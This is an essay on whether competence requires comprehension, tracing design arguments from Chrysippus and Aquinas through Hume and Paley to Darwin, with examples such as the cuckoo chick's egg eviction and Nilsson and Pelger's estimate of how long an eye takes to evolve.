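# Whether Competence Requires Comprehension: The Belief That Only Intelligence Can Produce Highly Capable Things

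## What the claim says

The belief that only intelligence can produce highly capable things has a long history in theology and artificial intelligence. In theology it underlies the design argument, which reasons from the order of living things to an intelligent designer. In the early decades of artificial intelligence it led many researchers to expect that a machine would match human experts only by thinking much as they do. Both fields tie competence to comprehension, but the behaviour of one young bird shows that an animal can be competent without comprehending what it does.

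The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other species and leaves the hosts to raise its young. About two days after hatching, while still naked and blind, the cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs over the rim of the nest. In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* (1872 edition), Charles Darwin passed on a report of a chick that threw out its foster-brothers before it could hold up its head. The observer put one back, and the chick threw it out again.

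Cuckoo chicks that clear the nest get the foster parents' care to themselves, and they grow and survive better than chicks that share. *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence* (Anderson, Moskát and colleagues, 2009) explains why even the odd timing makes sense. The mother cuckoo looks far better equipped to remove the eggs, but hosts typically abandon a nest that holds only a single foreign egg. A chick that waited to remove them would have to compete for food in the meantime. To measure how eviction affects growth, the team left the host's eggs in 21 great reed warbler nests in Hungary and removed them from 17 others. The chicks that had to evict eggs were about 2.4 grams lighter on days three to five and about 4.8 grams lighter on days six to eight, but they had caught up by the time they left the nest, at around 85 grams.

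So there is a good reason for eviction, which ornithologists needed experiments to work out. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), the chick follows its routine "without any comprehension of its rationale".

### Competence and comprehension

In this report, competence is the ability to do a task reliably, judged by results. Comprehension, or understanding, is a grasp of what one is doing and why it works. It comes in degrees and shows in the ability to explain, adapt and handle new cases.

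The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann make nearly the same distinction in *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026). They treat competence as a matter of behaviour and understanding as a matter of how a mind is organised. A novice driver may know the rule that you pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic can predict which repair will work, because she knows that the radiator cools the fluid, that the fluid has to circulate, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow.

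The obvious test of competence is a track record. It takes a long time to collect and usually covers routine conditions, so it can hide a weakness that appears only when conditions change. Queloz and Beckmann list other tests for comprehension: asking for an explanation or a forecast, setting an unusually hard problem, asking what would happen if something were different, and looking at the mistakes. A person who understands a subject tends to make mistakes in a pattern that reflects the limits of their understanding, while a person who doesn't makes erratic ones. A student who has memorised the answers can get a perfect exam score and still fail all of these tests. The tests are fallible, and the case for trusting them rests mostly on experience with people.

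Some philosophers would drop the distinction between competence and comprehension. Robert Brandom holds that understanding is practical mastery. If he is right, a wide enough competence would count as comprehension by definition, and the question of whether competence requires comprehension would nearly disappear. Queloz and Beckmann reply that two people can have identical track records and still differ in how they will handle an unfamiliar case. That seems a good enough reason to keep the distinction.

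Animals can't explain their behavior, but we can change their situation and watch what they do. The *Origin of Species* describes how the naturalist Pierre Huber did this with a caterpillar that builds a complicated hammock in stages. Huber took a caterpillar that had finished the sixth stage and put it in a hammock built only to the third. It repeated the fourth, fifth and sixth stages, which looks sensible. Then Huber took a caterpillar that had reached the third stage and put it in a hammock finished to the sixth. Although most of its work was already done, the caterpillar seemed forced to start again from the third stage and tried to build what was already there.

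Darwin's report of the cuckoo describes no such experiment. A chick that fully understood its situation would also throw out a nestling that had been put back in the nest. A better clue is that the urge to evict usually disappears when the chick is about five days old. The chick is growing stronger then, and a nestmate would still take some of its food, so a chick that understood the purpose of eviction would presumably continue. This inference is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the timing fits a routine that stops at a set age.

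Animals comprehend some things. Darwin thought that a small amount of judgment often enters into instinct, even in simple animals. He mentioned bees that stopped laboriously collecting resin when they found a cement of wax and turpentine that a naturalist had spread on some trees.

### Three claims

"Only intelligence can produce highly capable things" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another.

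The *maker claim* is that a highly capable thing can be produced only by something that understands how to make it. The *performer claim* is that a thing can perform a demanding task well only if it understands the task. The *likeness claim* is that the understanding behind high capability must resemble human intelligence.

The first two are about different parties, so there are four possible combinations:

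| | Performer understands the task | Performer does not understand the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker understands** | A trained apprentice | A pocket calculator |
| **Maker does not understand** | A human being, as evolution made one | A cuckoo chick |

A pocket calculator does not know what arithmetic is, though the engineers who design it do. Before the 1940s, when "computers" were people, it was less obvious that calculation could be done without this knowledge. Dennett points out that many of these people had degrees in mathematics, and credits the mathematician Alan Turing with seeing that they could do the work without knowing what arithmetic was. An apprentice's "maker" is the master who trained them, in the sense that the master produced their skill, and both of them understand the trade.

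A human being belongs in the lower left cell only for tasks like proving a theorem or repairing an engine, where people understand what they are doing but the process that gave them their brains did not understand what it was doing. In a 2017 review of one of Dennett's books in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who rejects Dennett's account of consciousness, lists many things that people do without understanding how, such as digesting a meal, moving the right muscles to grasp a doorknob, and turning vibrations at the eardrum into sentences. For those tasks, a person belongs in the same cell as the cuckoo.

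If the maker claim is true, the bottom row is empty, at least for highly capable things. If the performer claim is true, the same goes for the right-hand column. A calculator is therefore evidence against only the performer claim. A human being is evidence against only the maker claim, if evolution really did make humans, and the cuckoo chick is evidence against both. A defender of either claim can reply that multiplying, or tipping eggs out of a nest, isn't demanding enough to count. But then the defender has to explain where "demanding" begins, and stick to that answer when a machine or an animal gets past that point.

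The likeness claim doesn't appear in the table because it concerns the kind of understanding, not who has it. Someone could hold that every capable thing needs a maker with understanding, but that the maker's mind may be nothing like ours. Someone else could reject the maker and performer claims and still think that whenever understanding produces capability, it is the human sort. Queloz and Beckmann give one reason to doubt this. People have to show others that they understand and teach what they know, which pushes human understanding toward a few principles that can be put into words. A system under pressure only to predict accurately has no such need, and may develop a grasp of its subject that predicts well but that nobody can interpret.

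A traditional theist would fill in the bottom row differently. If God designed the cuckoo, it belongs beside the calculator, as a device whose maker knew exactly what it was for. If God also designed human beings, they belong beside the apprentice, and the bottom row is empty. Some theists could move only human beings and leave the cuckoo where it is. Dennett cites the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who accepts natural selection as the explanation of adaptations but thinks it could not have produced human minds without God's help.

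The table also covers only each thing's immediate maker. The calculator's engineers had makers too, and those makers had makers. Many theists accept evolution as the means God used, and they can agree that natural selection involves no understanding while insisting that the chain of makers began with understanding. Dennett thinks the chain began without any understanding and that minds arrived late.

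The maker claim belongs to natural theology. *Teleonomy* (2023), a review of the idea of purpose in biology, attributes a strong form of it to William Paley, who thought that only an intelligent Creator could be a sufficient cause. The performer claim is closer to common sense than to any school of thought. In *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012), Dennett treats it as an assumption that everyday schooling relies on. Many early AI researchers held the likeness claim.

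### Variation and selection

If a maker need not understand what it makes, something else must explain how it can produce highly capable things. The main candidate is blind variation with selection. "Blind" means that the variations arise without regard to whether they will be useful. Nagel's review quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's definition of evolution by natural selection, which requires that members of a population vary, that the differences affect how much they reproduce, and that the differences are heritable. The definition does not include a goal. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025), in discussing the biologist Richard Dawkins, notes that human makers of watches and telescopes, by contrast, have a purpose in view before they begin.

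Cumulative selection is powerful because each round starts from what the last one kept. The *Origin of Species* gives the example of the tumbler pigeon, a breed that turns somersaults in the air. Darwin doubted that anyone would have thought of teaching a pigeon to tumble, or could have taught one. Some pigeon presumably showed a slight tendency to do it, breeders kept the best tumblers in each generation, and after many generations there were birds near Glasgow that could not fly eighteen inches without going head over heels. The breeders used their minds to choose the birds they liked, but none of them had to know how to build a bird that tumbles.

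### Measuring selection in bits

The amount of selection is usually measured in bits. Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of two takes 1 bit and picking one of 1,024 takes 10.

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1956) points out that the amount of selection needed to pick the same thing depends on what it is picked from. He imagines wanting a plumber, knowing only two, Brown and Green, and choosing Green, which is a one-bit selection. A secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

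Often several outcomes would do equally well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave a more general version in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take the logarithm of the inverse:

bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least this good)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a small example. If there are eight possible outcomes and the second best occurs, two of the eight are at least that good, so the result counts as log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2 bits of optimisation.

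Cumulative selection can take far fewer trials than guessing. A lock with ten switches, each of which can be up or down, has 1,024 settings. If only one setting opens it, opening the lock is a 10-bit selection, and trying settings at random takes about a thousand attempts on average. Now suppose a lamp gets brighter whenever one more switch is in the right position. A device can flip each switch in turn, keeping the change if the lamp brightens and reversing it if the lamp dims. Ten trials are then enough, each worth one bit, and the device doesn't need to understand what a lock is.

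The second method is better than the first only if the lamp signals partial success. Darwin accepted the same condition, writing that a complex instinct can arise by natural selection only through many slight variations, each of them beneficial. Even with the lamp, the method can get stuck if any one change from the present setting makes things worse while a much better setting is several changes away.

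A score in bits doesn't measure cleverness. A comment on Yudkowsky's post compares two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits in which all neighbouring digits match. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. The second is to output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, but the task is harder for a programmer. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already spotted the pattern, and that it would be the harder of the two for a searcher trying strings at random. That seems right, but it means the score reflects the size of the target, not the cleverness of whoever hit it. A high score is strong evidence that something did a lot of selecting, but it leaves open whether that something understood what it was doing.

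## Arguments from design before Darwin

Many philosophers before Darwin attributed the order in living things to a mind. They accepted that an eye knows nothing about optics and that an acorn doesn't know how to build an oak. But they argued that if a thing serves a purpose it doesn't understand, something else must have understood the purpose. Defenders of this design argument therefore used the lack of comprehension in eyes and acorns as evidence that an intelligent being had made them.

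Defenders of design before Darwin argued in three ways. Some laid down a general rule about what a cause can produce, some drew an analogy between nature and the things people make, and others held that an intelligent designer explains the evidence better than any rival explanation. Many writers combined these arguments, but an objection that defeats the analogy may not affect the rule. Only the analogy gives much support to the claim that the designer resembles a human mind.

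The Scottish philosopher David Hume was the most thorough critic of all three, in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*. Hume died in August 1776, and his nephew published the book in 1779, more than twenty years before Paley's *Natural Theology*. Of its three main speakers, Cleanthes defends design by analogy, Demea thinks God's nature is beyond human understanding, and the sceptic Philo supplies most of the objections.

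### Rules about what a cause can produce

An early design argument comes from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who lived in the third century BC. Cicero has a Stoic called Balbus present it in *De natura deorum* (*On the Nature of the Gods*, 45 BC). Chrysippus argued that if nature contains something that human reason and strength could not make, then whatever made it is better than a human being. Since humans could not have made the heavens, he concluded that whatever did is better than a human being, and that "god" is the best name for it. The first premise looks false, because rivers cut canyons that nobody in Cicero's time could have dug, and a river isn't better than a person in any way that involves reason.

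In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas, in the *Summa theologiae*, offered a rule about purposes. It is the last of his "five ways" of proving that God exists:

1. Things without intelligence, such as natural bodies, act for an end. The evidence is that they nearly always act in the same way, and so as to get the best result.
2. So they reach their end by design and not by luck.
3. A thing without intelligence can't move towards an end unless a being with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
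4. So some intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends, and this being is God.

*Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* points out that the text gives little guidance on which kinds of purposive activity Aquinas had in mind. The argument also has a gap before its conclusion, since each thing could need a director without one being directing them all. But the third step is the one that matters for the maker claim, and the archer only illustrates it. We know that arrows need archers because we have watched people shoot, but nobody has watched anyone direct an acorn toward becoming an oak. Defenders of Aquinas often add that a future end can affect the present only if a mind already has it in view. This gives a reason for the third step, but it overlooks the possibility that a thing exists now because of what earlier things like it did, which is how natural selection explains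 an eye.

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes stated a much broader rule, that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect. He thought reality came in degrees. A thing has more reality than its properties, and an infinite being has more than a finite one. In the Third Meditation, he used the rule to prove God's existence from his own idea of an infinitely perfect being. He held that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the idea represents. Since he was finite and imperfect, he concluded that he could not have caused this idea and that an infinitely perfect being must exist.

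The Dutch priest Caterus objected to Descartes that what an idea represents is not an actual thing and needs no cause. Descartes replied with the example of a man who has in his head the plan of a very intricate machine. If we asked how he came by it, we would not accept the answer that it is only an idea. He may have seen such a machine, studied mechanics, or been clever enough to invent it, but something must account for the plan's intricacy. In his synopsis of the *Meditations*, Descartes traced such an idea either to the man's own knowledge or to that of someone who passed the idea on to him. On this view, people can pass on understanding, but it can't come from anything that has less of it. In the 1950s, Ashby took up a version of the same question about machines and their designers.

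The second set of objections in *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies*, mainly the work of the friar Marin Mersenne, includes an apparent counterexample to the rule. Lifeless things such as sun, rain and earth seemed to produce flies and plants. Many people still believed that flies could arise without parents. Descartes answered that an animal without reason has no perfection that lifeless bodies lack, and that if it did have one, the perfection must have come from elsewhere. The first half of this answer preserves the rule, but nobody can then use the rule to argue from a fly to a designer, because the fly, even with its wings and eyes, contains nothing greater than mud does.

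In book IV, chapter 10 of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), Locke relied on a rule that applies only to minds: unthinking matter can no more produce a thinking being than nothing can produce matter. He started from the certainty that he existed and had knowledge. Since nothing can come from nothing, he argued, something must have existed from eternity. That eternal thing must have knowledge, because otherwise there could never have been any. To support his rule, Locke invited the reader to imagine dividing matter as finely as they liked. Tiny grains push and resist one another just as big ones do, and rearranging them only changes their positions.

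Elsewhere in the *Essay* Locke allowed that God might have given the power of thought to suitably arranged matter. So he insisted only that thought must have a thinking source, not that a thinker must be made of something special. The weak point in his argument is the remark about positions, because new positions can make a great difference. The wheels of a watch, for example, keep time only when they are put together in the right way. Locke could reply that keeping time is only a kind of motion, while thinking is something else. His argument depends on whether that is true, and dividing matter into smaller grains doesn't settle it.

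Hume's objection to all such rules is that only experience can teach us what causes what. For all we can tell in advance, Philo says, matter may contain a source of order within itself, just as mind may. In Part 7 Demea puts the maker claim as a question, asking how order can come from anything that does not perceive the order it gives. Philo answers with familiar examples. A tree gives order to the tree that springs from it "without knowing the order", an animal does the same for its offspring, and such cases are more common than cases of order from reason. Demea could say that the order in trees and animals ultimately comes from design, but that is the point in dispute. To establish it, he would have to prove that order by its nature belongs to thought and could never belong to matter on its own. Neither Aquinas nor Descartes supports his rule with such a proof.

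### Makers who do not think as humans do

Even if one of these rules were sound, it would support only the maker claim. Descartes allowed that a cause might contain the perfections of its effect in some higher form, so the cause need not resemble the effect. Aquinas concluded that an intelligent being directs nature, but he denied that God reasons from premises to conclusions. He thought that God knows everything in a single act, and that words such as "wise" apply to God and to people only by analogy.

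Many theologians were firmer still in denying that God's mind resembles a human one. Hume's Demea quotes Nicolas Malebranche, a French priest and philosopher, who warned against supposing that God has human ideas just because we know of nothing more perfect than a human mind. Demea adds that the ancient philosopher Plotinus would not ascribe understanding to the deity at all. If that is right, Plotinus also gave up the claim that highly capable things need an intelligent maker, at least for the first cause of everything.

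Demea argues that God's mind must differ from a human mind. Human thoughts and feelings come and go, but traditional theists hold that God is perfectly simple and never changes, so God cannot have one thought after another. Cleanthes replies that a mind without distinct and successive thoughts is "no mind at all", and that people who believe God has such a mind are atheists without knowing it.

That seems too strong, because the idea of comprehension doesn't require one thought to follow another. But Cleanthes is right that the less God's understanding has in common with ours, the less we learn from hearing that the maker of the eye understood it.

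### The analogy with things people make

Balbus also argues by analogy in Cicero's dialogue. The philosopher Posidonius had recently built a sphere that reproduced the motions of the sun, the moon and the five planets then known. Balbus says that if somebody carried it to Scythia or Britain, nobody there, however uncivilised, would doubt that reason had produced it. Yet some philosophers doubt whether reason produced the heavens, which make the same motions on a vastly greater scale. They must think, he says, that Archimedes, who built an earlier model, showed more skill in copying the heavens than nature did in making them. The Stoics thought the world itself was a living and rational being, so they did not place this reason outside the world, as a watchmaker is outside a watch.

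Cleanthes's version in the *Dialogues* is more explicit. He describes nature as one great machine made up of countless smaller ones, in which means fit ends as they do in human products, only much better. Since like effects have like causes, he infers that the author of nature is somewhat like a human mind, with greater powers in proportion to the greater work. Cleanthes says the argument proves God's existence and God's similarity to the human mind at once. He is right to link the two, because the argument's only evidence for a maker is nature's resemblance to human work, so any support it gives is for a humanlike maker.

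An argument from analogy therefore gets weaker as the resemblance does. Philo's example is that once we have found that blood circulates in some people, we can be sure it circulates in others. Finding that it circulates in frogs and fishes gives only a strong presumption that it does in people. Those who inferred from animals that sap circulates in plants, he says, turned out to be wrong. A universe resembles a house even less than a plant resembles a frog, and although we have seen many houses being built, nobody has seen the origin of a world.

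Philo also asks what special privilege "this little agitation of the brain" has that we should make thought the model for the whole universe. On our small planet alone he counts three sources of order besides reason: instinct, generation and vegetation. On a planet of spiders, it would seem obvious that a spider had spun the world from its belly. If we must judge the world's origin by what the world resembles, he argues, it more likely grew than was made, since it looks more like an animal or a vegetable than like a watch or a knitting-loom. Philo doesn't believe this theory, because he thinks the evidence is too thin to support any account of the world's origin. He offers it to show how easily the same method yields a different answer.

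The analogy raises another problem, because if the world resembles the things people make, its maker may resemble people. People build ships in teams, so perhaps a committee of gods built the world. Human builders make mistakes, learn on the job and die. This world might be the first rough attempt of an infant deity who later abandoned it in embarrassment. Cleanthes is unmoved because all these suggestions still involve design. That is a fair answer if he only wants to show that the world had some kind of maker, but it supports little of what he set out to prove about God.

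Cleanthes's best reply is to imagine a library in which books grow and reproduce like plants. If you opened one and found the *Iliad*, you would not doubt that its first ancestor came from a mind, however many generations of books lay in between. Yet even the crudest living body, he says, has more parts and more contrivance than the finest piece of writing. The narrator reports that Philo was embarrassed, and Demea interrupts before Philo can answer. Philo could have said that the example is biased, because we know from experience that books have authors, whereas every animal whose origin anyone has witnessed came from other animals.

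By Part 12 Philo grants that the cause of order in the universe probably bears "some remote analogy to human intelligence". He also suggests that the rotting of a turnip bears some remote analogy to human thought, so his concession gives little support to the claim that the cause of order resembles a human mind.

### Paley's watch

The clergyman William Paley, in *Natural Theology* (1802), imagines crossing a heath and finding a watch. For a stone it might do to say that it had always been there, but not for a watch. His argument then goes as follows:

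1. The parts of the watch have the shapes, sizes and positions they need to move a pointer and show the hour. With other shapes or another arrangement, the watch would not move, or would move to no purpose.
2. So the watch had a maker who "comprehended its construction, and designed its use".
3. The works of nature show the same fitting of means to ends, and to a far greater degree.
4. So they too had an intelligent maker.

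The second step is the maker claim almost word for word. For the third step, Paley compares an eye with a telescope. Light entering an eye from water needs a more curved surface to focus it than light entering from air, and a fish's lens is much rounder than a land animal's.

This looks like Cleanthes's analogy, but Paley tried to make it rest on fewer assumptions. He says we could infer that a watch had a maker even if we had never seen one made and couldn't understand how anyone could make one. If so, we could infer that the world had a maker without having seen a world made. The inference also holds if the maker belongs to another species or has, in some respects, a different nature. Paley did not commit himself to a humanlike designer, although in the chapter *Personality of the Deity* he insisted that anything able to contrive and design must be a person.

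Paley's argument is strongest later in the book, where he compares design with other explanations. We see intelligence produce things of this kind all the time, he argues, and have never seen anything else produce them. Chance can make a wart or a pimple, he says, but has never made an eye. He objects that a "principle of order" is only a name until somebody explains what it is. It also doesn't fit the facts, he argues, because a blind principle would produce order everywhere, and we find exact order in eyes but not in coastlines, where it would be of no use.

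Balbus had already argued against chance. Anyone who believes that colliding atoms formed the world, he says, should also believe that countless metal letters, thrown on the ground, could spell out the *Annals* of the poet Ennius. He doubted that chance could produce even a single line. His Latin alphabet had 21 letters. If a line has about 40 letters, the chance of getting it in one throw is roughly one in 10⁵³, which is a selection of 40 × log₂ 21, or about 176 bits. Balbus was right about a single throw, but in his example every throw starts over, without keeping the letters that landed correctly in the one before.

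Paley spends several pages on the rival hypothesis closest to Darwin's theory, that every possible form of plant and animal once existed and the badly made ones perished. He objects that we see no such experiments going on now. If nature had tried everything that could live, there ought to be mermaids and centaurs, or at least nations of people without fingernails. He adds that the hypothesis can't explain why the survivors fall into orderly species and genera. These are good objections to a process that tries every form and discards the failures, but not to cumulative selection, which Paley did not consider and which would leave most imaginable animals untried.

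Paley's argument also depends partly on his choice of words. "There cannot be design without a designer" is true if "design" means a plan in someone's mind. But what we observe in an eye is parts working together to produce sight. Paley calls this "contrivance", a word that already implies a contriver.

### The watch that makes watches

Paley anticipated the objection that animals reproduce and watches don't. In his second chapter, the finder discovers that the watch contains a mould, or a set of lathes and files, with which it makes another watch like itself. Paley thinks the finder should now admire the maker even more. He argues that the first watch produces the second only in the sense in which a stream grinds corn. The stream drives the mill but did not build it. In his view, whoever put the tools inside the first watch is the real maker of all the later ones, just as if he had made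 them by hand.

Paley then applies this to living things, in terms a modern biologist could accept. A plant has "no comprehension of the nature or use of what it produces". A hen knows no more about the inside of her egg than if she were inanimate, and can't change a single feather of the chick. Human parents are intelligent, but they use none of their intelligence in forming a child. Paley compares a father's role in producing a child to a gardener's in producing a tulip. He thus accepts all of Philo's examples of order from things that do not understand it, but denies that they explain where the order first came from.

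Paley is right that copying a design does not explain it, and that a longer line of exact copies doesn't help. He compares such a line to a hanging chain, which can't hold itself up however many links we add. But he concedes that if the difficulty got smaller the further back we went, then by going back indefinitely "we might exhaust it". He sees no sign of that in his self-copying watches, because each is as complicated as the one before. His argument therefore works only if the ancestors were as intricate as their descendants. If copies sometimes differ a little, and the better ones leave more copies, the earliest ancestor can be far simpler than the latest descendant, which meets Paley's condition.

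### Hume's shipbuilder

Hume had described the gradual improvement of ships in Part 5 of the *Dialogues*. Philo says that a fine ship gives us a high opinion of the carpenter's ingenuity, until we find that he is "a stupid mechanic" who copied other builders. The art he copied had improved slowly over many ages of trial and error. Philo suggests that makers might likewise have botched many worlds before they made this one.

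Philo uses the carpenter to show that a perfect world would not prove a perfect God, but the example is a stronger objection to Descartes. The carpenter has the plan of an intricate machine in his head. He did not derive it from his own knowledge of mechanics, and he need not have learned it from anyone who understood the whole ship, since each earlier builder may have contributed one small correction. A follower of Descartes can answer that the *total* cause of the plan includes every builder and every failed boat, and that together they contain as much reality as the plan does. That may be true, but then the rule no longer implies that anybody understood the ship. Hume offered no evidence about real shipwrights, but researchers on traditional boats and bows have since gathered some.

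The example still involves minds, because Hume's list of what improved the art includes deliberations and controversies as well as trials and mistakes. In Part 8 Philo tries to do without minds by reviving an idea of the ancient philosopher Epicurus. He supposes that there is a finite amount of matter, always in motion, and endless time. Sooner or later the particles would fall into every possible arrangement. Most arrangements would break up at once, but one that could maintain itself would last, and its parts would look as if somebody had fitted them together. Philo says it is no use marvelling at how well the parts of an animal suit one another, because an animal whose parts didn't suit one another would die immediately.

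Cleanthes answers that Philo's hypothesis explains only what is strictly necessary for survival. He argues that humans could have survived with one eye and one ear, and without horses, or camels in the deserts of Africa and Arabia. Philo admits that the hypothesis is "so far incomplete and imperfect", but adds that every other account of the origin of the world is too.

Hume did not have a mechanism that could produce living things without a designer. He noted in Part 7 that trees and animals pass their order on to their offspring. He also described how a craft improves when people copy and correct it (Part 5), and how unstable arrangements disappear while stable ones remain (Part 8), but he never combined these ideas. The particles of Part 8 inherit nothing, so the selection among their arrangements is not cumulative. He also did not suggest that offspring might differ slightly from their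 parents in ways that help some of them leave more descendants. That idea would have answered Cleanthes's objection about the second eye.

Hume could show that the design argument was weak, but without such a mechanism he could not offer a better explanation of the eye. In Part 12 Cleanthes complains, correctly at the time, that critics of design never put anything "precise and determinate" in its place.

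## Darwin and the charge that ignorance cannot design

Darwin supplied the precise alternative that Cleanthes had asked for. *On the Origin of Species*, published in November 1859, starts from facts that breeders and naturalists already knew. Plants and animals vary, pass on many of their differences, and produce far more young than can survive. Inherited differences that help with survival and breeding therefore become more common. They accumulate as they did in the tumbler pigeon, but without a breeder to select them.

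Even a tiny advantage spreads quickly by geological standards. Suppose that one animal in a thousand has an inherited difference that gives it 1 percent more surviving offspring than the others, and that all its offspring inherit the difference. The ratio of animals with the difference to animals without it then grows by 1 percent per generation, and after about 700 generations the two groups are equal in number. Nobody has to compare the animals or notice which are better. A difference that starts with a single animal usually disappears by chance, because that animal or its few descendants die for unrelated reasons, so selection works best on differences that arise repeatedly.

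### Darwin on the eye

Darwin wrote that the idea of natural selection forming an eye "seems, I freely confess, absurd in the highest degree". He thought this impression came from a failure of imagination, and that the difficulty would go away if every part of the body varied a little, the struggle for existence preserved the useful variations, and there had been a series of simpler eyes, each useful to the animal that had it.

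The last condition is the hard one. Soft tissue rarely fossilises, so Darwin looked for simple eyes in living animals. Some have only a cluster of pigment cells, which can tell light from dark. Certain starfish have small pits in the pigment layer, filled with a clear jelly that bulges outward. The jelly concentrates light but doesn't form an image. The lancelet, a small fishlike animal, has a little sac of transparent skin with a nerve and a lining of pigment. Darwin could go on from there to eyes with lenses. The series shows that much simpler eyes than ours are useful to the animals that have them, which answers the objection that half an eye is no use. It doesn't give the history of the human eye, because none of these animals is our ancestor.

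Darwin also took up Paley's comparison between the eye and the telescope. Since the best human minds had perfected the telescope over many years, he wrote, people naturally infer that something similar formed the eye. But he asked what right we have to assume that the Creator works "by intellectual powers like those of man". This is an objection to likening the Creator's mind to ours, and it doesn't deny that a Creator exists. Darwin then described a process that needs no intellectual powers. It begins with a thick layer of transparent tissue above a light-sensitive nerve. The tissue slowly varies in density, thickness and curvature. Each new version multiplies by the million, and the versions that give a more distinct image replace the others. Over millions of years, he thought, this could produce an optical instrument better than one of glass.

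In this passage Darwin described natural selection as a power "always intently watching" each slight alteration, which makes it sound like a mind. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, thought such language confused readers. Darwin replied that chemists speak of the "elective affinities" of substances without supposing that an acid chooses anything. The "watching" means only that animals that see less clearly miss more food and get caught more often.

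### How long an eye would take

Darwin could only say that the process would take a very long time. Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated an upper limit on that time. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch sinks into a cup, so that light from different directions falls on different cells. Then the opening of the cup narrows, which sharpens the image as in a pinhole camera. Finally, part of the clear material filling the cup becomes denser and forms a lens, which grows rounder and moves until it focuses light on the cells at the back. They used optics to calculate how much detail the eye could pick up, and found that it improved throughout.

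To measure the distance travelled, they divided the whole transformation into changes of 1 percent in some length, width or protein density. It came to 1,829 steps. Compounded, that is a factor of about 80 million:

1.01^1,829 ≈ 80,130,000

A rod one millimetre long that grew by this factor would be 80 kilometres long.

The next step was to estimate how fast selection could bring about such changes. Nilsson and Pelger used a standard formula from animal breeding, in which the change per generation is the product of three numbers. They assumed that half of the variation in a trait is inherited (0.5), that the trait typically varies by 1 percent of its average (0.01), and that selection is very weak (an intensity of 0.01). This gives

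0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

or 0.005 percent per generation. The number of generations, n, then follows:

1.00005^n ≈ 80,130,000, so n ≈ 364,000

The figure is just under 364,000 generations, or the same number of years for a small sea animal that breeds once a year. Nilsson and Pelger called the estimate pessimistic because they chose low values throughout and added up the changes as if they happened one after another, when several parts of an eye could change at once.

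*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work is a theoretical model, though people sometimes describe it as a computer simulation of evolution. It had no virtual animals that mutated and competed. Nilsson and Pelger knew what a camera eye looks like and chose the route to it themselves, so a critic could say that two intelligent makers designed this eye too. But Nilsson and Pelger only had to show that a route exists on which every small step improves the animal's sight. If there is one, animals can evolve along it without anyone foreseeing the result.

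The model assumes that selection always favours seeing more detail and that suitable variation never runs out. It also ignores the dead ends where step-by-step selection can get stuck. In *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye*, an undergraduate physics thesis, Dov Rhodes (2007) tried to measure the effect of these dead ends using genetic algorithms, which are programs that vary and select candidate solutions. Rhodes concluded that ignoring dead ends makes the calculated time too short by a factor of at least five, and probably more. Five times the estimate is about 1.8 million generations. Even a hundred times would be about 36 million generations, and animals have had eyes for more than 500 million years.

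A more serious limitation is that the model starts with cells that already respond to light. It leaves out how those cells arose, as well as the nerves and brain that an animal needs to use an image. Nilsson and Pelger's result covers the optics of the eye, the part that Paley compared with a telescope.

### "Absolute Ignorance"

One of the clearest statements of Darwin's idea came from an opponent. In 1867 "a graduate of the University of Cambridge" published *The Darwinian theory of the transmutation of species*, a long attack on the *Origin*. Dennett, who made a passage from it famous, gives the author as MacKenzie and the year as 1868, but library catalogues attribute the book to Robert Mackenzie Beverley and date it to 1867. Beverley was a Yorkshire magistrate and religious controversialist who had left the Quakers and joined the Plymouth Brethren.

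Beverley wrote that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer". He took the theory's fundamental principle to be that, to make a flawless machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". He said Darwin seemed to regard Absolute Ignorance as "fully qualified to take the place of Absolute Wisdom" wherever creative skill is needed. Beverley called this a "strange inversion of reasoning", a phrase Dennett later adopted with approval.

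Beverley's summary is accurate. Darwin did deny that anything in natural selection knows how to make an eye, and Beverley saw that this was the heart of the theory when many readers were arguing about apes. But the word "artificer" is misleading because it suggests that ignorance makes the eye. Eyes evolve because some animals leave more offspring than others, and optics affects which animals survive even though nothing in the process understands it.

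Beverley thought that anyone who saw the principle stated plainly would reject it. His argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a theory by showing that it leads to something false. It works only if we already know that the conclusion is false. The conclusion Beverley draws from the theory is that a maker need not know how to make what it makes, so his argument persuades only people who already believe that a maker must know this. He gives no separate reason in the passage to believe it.

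### Hodge: the theory denies design

Charles Hodge, a theologian at Princeton, examined the same point more carefully in *What Is Darwinism?* (1874). He answered the title's question with "It is Atheism." Livingstone (2009), in *The Idea of Design*, remarks that this verdict has been repeated more often than explained. Hodge was judging the theory, and he accepted that Darwin himself believed in a Creator. He also thought a Christian could believe in evolution, as long as God intended the results.

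Hodge divided Darwinism into three parts: species evolved from earlier species, natural selection brought this about, and nobody designed the outcome. Lamarck had already taught the first, and Darwin acknowledged that William Wells in 1813 and Patrick Matthew in 1831 had anticipated the second. Hodge concluded that only the denial of design was distinctive. This understates Darwin's contribution, since he did far more with natural selection than Wells or Matthew had. But Hodge was right that the denial of design was what put the theory in conflict with natural theology.

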